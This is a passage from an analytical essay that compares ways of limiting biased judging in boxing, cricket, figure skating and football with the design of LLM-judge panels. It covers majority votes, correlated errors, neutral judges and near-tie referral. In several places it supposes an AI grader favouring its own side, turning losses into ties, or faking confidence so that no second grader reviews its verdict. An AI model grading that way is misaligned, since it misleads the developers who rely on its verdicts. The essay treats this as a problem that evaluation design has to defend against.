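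A majority vote also limits a biased judge more in clear cases than in ties. Suppose one of three judges always votes for the favoured side. That vote matters only when the other two disagree. If the two sides are equal, the fair judges disagree half the time, and the favoured side wins 75% of the time. If the favoured side is clearly worse and each fair judge is right 98% of the time, it wins only 4% of the time. Compared with letting the biased judge decide alone, the panel removes half of that judge's power in ties and almost all of it in clear cases.

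For boxing, Baumann and Singleton propose awarding each round to the boxer favored by most of the judges, then counting rounds instead of scorecards. A partisan judge could then change only the rounds on which the other two disagreed. If each fair judge misreads a round 10% of the time, they disagree in 18% of rounds, or about two per fight. The partisan judge also has to score each round before knowing whether the other two disagree.

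In the simulations, the favoured boxer won undeservedly 12.5 times as often as the opponent under the current rule, and about twice as often under the proposed rule. Baumann and Singleton report that, under the proposed rule, the favoured boxer won 13.4% of evenly matched fights and the opponent won 19.3%. Those figures look transposed, since a judge who only adds rounds for one boxer can't make that boxer less likely to win than an equal opponent. Either way, the favoured boxer wins far less often than under the current rule, where the figure is 47%. About two-thirds of these fights would end in a draw, compared with 42% now, which promoters and fans may not like.

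The proposal also makes honest panels more accurate. Suppose one boxer deserves two rounds of a three-round fight, and the three judges make two mistakes in total. Under the proposed rule, the mistakes change the winner only if two judges misjudge the same one of those two rounds, which can happen in six ways. Under the current rule, they change the winner if two judges each misjudge one of those rounds, even if not the same one, which can happen in 12 ways. In real fights, though, fair judges probably split mostly on the close rounds, and a partisan judge would still decide those.

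A developer could adapt this idea by having several LLM judges vote separately on accuracy, relevance and detail, then combining the majority verdicts with fixed weights. A judge could then no longer change the weights from case to case to suit an answer it favours, though it could still favour that answer when voting on individual criteria.

The calculations so far assume that graders make independent mistakes, but LLM judges' mistakes are correlated. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, like those of the MiniMax judges, the majority is right only 80.5% of the time. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a formula that assumed independence typically missed a panel's real accuracy by eight or nine percentage points, while one that allowed for the correlation typically missed by less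 than one.

Yang and colleagues also tried panels that mixed models from different families, and these too were less accurate than they would have been if their judges' errors had been independent. The judges shared a prompt, which may be part of the reason. Correlated errors don't necessarily favour anyone, but no voting rule can correct a bias that the whole panel shares. If three judges all prefer long answers, their agreement will only make the verdict look better supported, at three times the cost. A developer choosing a panel should therefore check how often the candidates make the same mistakes before deciding how many to use.

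### Choosing judges and publishing their marks

Organisers can also try to avoid appointing biased judges. International cricket used to let the home country supply both umpires for Test matches, the five-day form of the game. The ICC began requiring one neutral umpire in 1994 and two in 2002. Sacheti, Gregory-Smith and Paton (2015), in *Home Bias in Officiating*, found that home teams had an advantage in leg-before-wicket decisions when home umpires officiated, but not when both umpires were neutral. Home crowds were present in both cases, so the umpires' nationality seems to have mattered more than crowd noise. But television coverage and training also changed over those years, and may explain part of the difference.

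The AI counterpart is an LLM judge from a company with no model in the comparison. This removes self-preference and should weaken any preference for models from the judge's own family. But when every leading company has a model in the comparison, the neutral judge may be a weaker model that makes more mistakes. It may also have learned to favor another company's style by training on that company's outputs.

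Random selection is another option, but its effect depends on what is selected. For some years after the 2002 Olympic scandal, figure skating randomly chose which of the judges' marks would count. Suppose a computer picks nine judges out of 12, and one of the 12 adds b to an athlete's score. That judge's mark counts three-quarters of the time and raises the average by b/9 when it does, so the expected rise is b/12. Averaging all 12 marks would raise the score by b/12 every time. The draw therefore makes a bribe less certain to work but doesn't reduce the average bias.

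Assigning judges to events at random does more to limit bias, because no federation can then choose a loyal judge for the contest it cares about. It also gives auditors a baseline, as the near-random assignment of NBA referees did. A developer with several LLM judges could assign them to cases at random for the same reason, but the best judge for a topic would then often grade something else.

Figure skating also made its judges' marks anonymous after the scandal, to stop judges from trading votes. This kept a judge from proving to a partner that they had voted as promised, but it also kept outsiders from checking individual judges. Zitzewitz compared results before and after the change in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014) and found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew slightly. The sport changed its scoring system in the same period, so anonymity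 may not have caused the increase, but it evidently did not solve the problem. Skating went back to identifying each judge's marks in 2016, which is why reporters could add up the French judge's marks in 2026.

AI developers have good reason to hide the author's identity from the grader, since labels can shift scores. They have little to gain from hiding which judge gave which verdict to prevent vote trading, a less obvious danger among LLM judges that can't communicate. Publishing every judge's verdicts would let outsiders run tests for bias that they can't run on a single combined score.

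### What to do with near-ties

The most direct remedy is to stop the grader from deciding close cases. Suppose that, in the running example with a grader that makes no random errors, an independent measure identifies every comparison with a gap under 0.1s. These make up 8% of the total and include every flip. If the organiser settles them by drawing lots, each side wins half of them. The favoured side then wins the 46% of comparisons in which it is better by more than 0.1s, plus 4% from the draw, for a total of 50%.

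Drawing lots doesn't make the verdicts more accurate, but it stops the mistakes from all helping one side. The worse answer wins half of the cases in the band, or 4% of all comparisons, the same share as with the biased grader. The average loss of quality is also the same, at 0.002s per comparison. If the grader was already fair, drawing lots loses about 0.5% of the gain from perfect grading and has no benefit. Declaring a tie and giving each side half a win has the same effect on win rates without leaving the result to chance, but it doesn't work when a system has to deliver one answer.

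The method fails if the biased grader decides which cases are close. The grader sees the gap plus 0.1s, so it reports a near-tie when the favoured answer is really between 0 and 0.2s worse. These near-ties make up 8% of cases, and the favoured side wins half of them by lot. It also wins outright whenever its answer is better, which is half the time, so its total is 54%, the same as before. The table compares this with other ways of measuring the gap.

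| Who measures the gap | Lots decide gaps that appear to be under | Cases decided by lot | Favoured side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The biased grader | 0.1s | 8% | 54.0% |
| An exact independent measure | 0.1s | 8% | 50.0% |
| An independent measure with an error of 0.1s | 0.1s | 8% | 51.6% |
| An independent measure with an error of 0.1s | 0.2s | 16% | 50.3% |
| An independent measure with an error of 0.68s | 0.1s | 7% | 53.5% |

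Widening the band makes up for a slightly inaccurate measure. In the fourth row, drawing lots removes more than nine-tenths of the advantage and gives up about 2.5% of what perfect grading gains. The last row uses the error estimated earlier for one LLM judge. A second judge of that quality misses almost nine in ten of the flips because it can't identify which comparisons are close.

A grader that deliberately favours one side can also misuse ties. When the favoured answer is clearly worse, declaring it the winner would look suspicious, but calling the two equal turns a loss into half a win. An organiser who allows ties should therefore check how often each side receives them, as well as how often each side wins.

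Sending close cases to another grader can work better than drawing lots, even if the biased grader picks the cases. Suppose the biased grader refers every gap that looks smaller than 0.1s to a second grader who is fair and exact. In all of these cases the favoured answer is no better than its rival, so the second grader chooses the rival and every flip disappears. But if the second grader has an error of 0.68s, its verdicts on such small gaps are little better than chance, and the favoured side still wins 53.5% of all comparisons. The second grader has to be considerably more accurate than the first and free of its bias.

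Football prohibits referrals of this kind. IFAB requires the referee to make a decision before VAR gets involved, on the grounds that allowing "no decision" would lead to indecisive refereeing and too many reviews. An AI grader can refer a case without stopping a match, so the second opinion is the main expense. The greater risk is that the grader will express confidence whenever a referral might hurt the side it favours. A developer can limit this by also sending a random share of the confident verdicts to the second grader.
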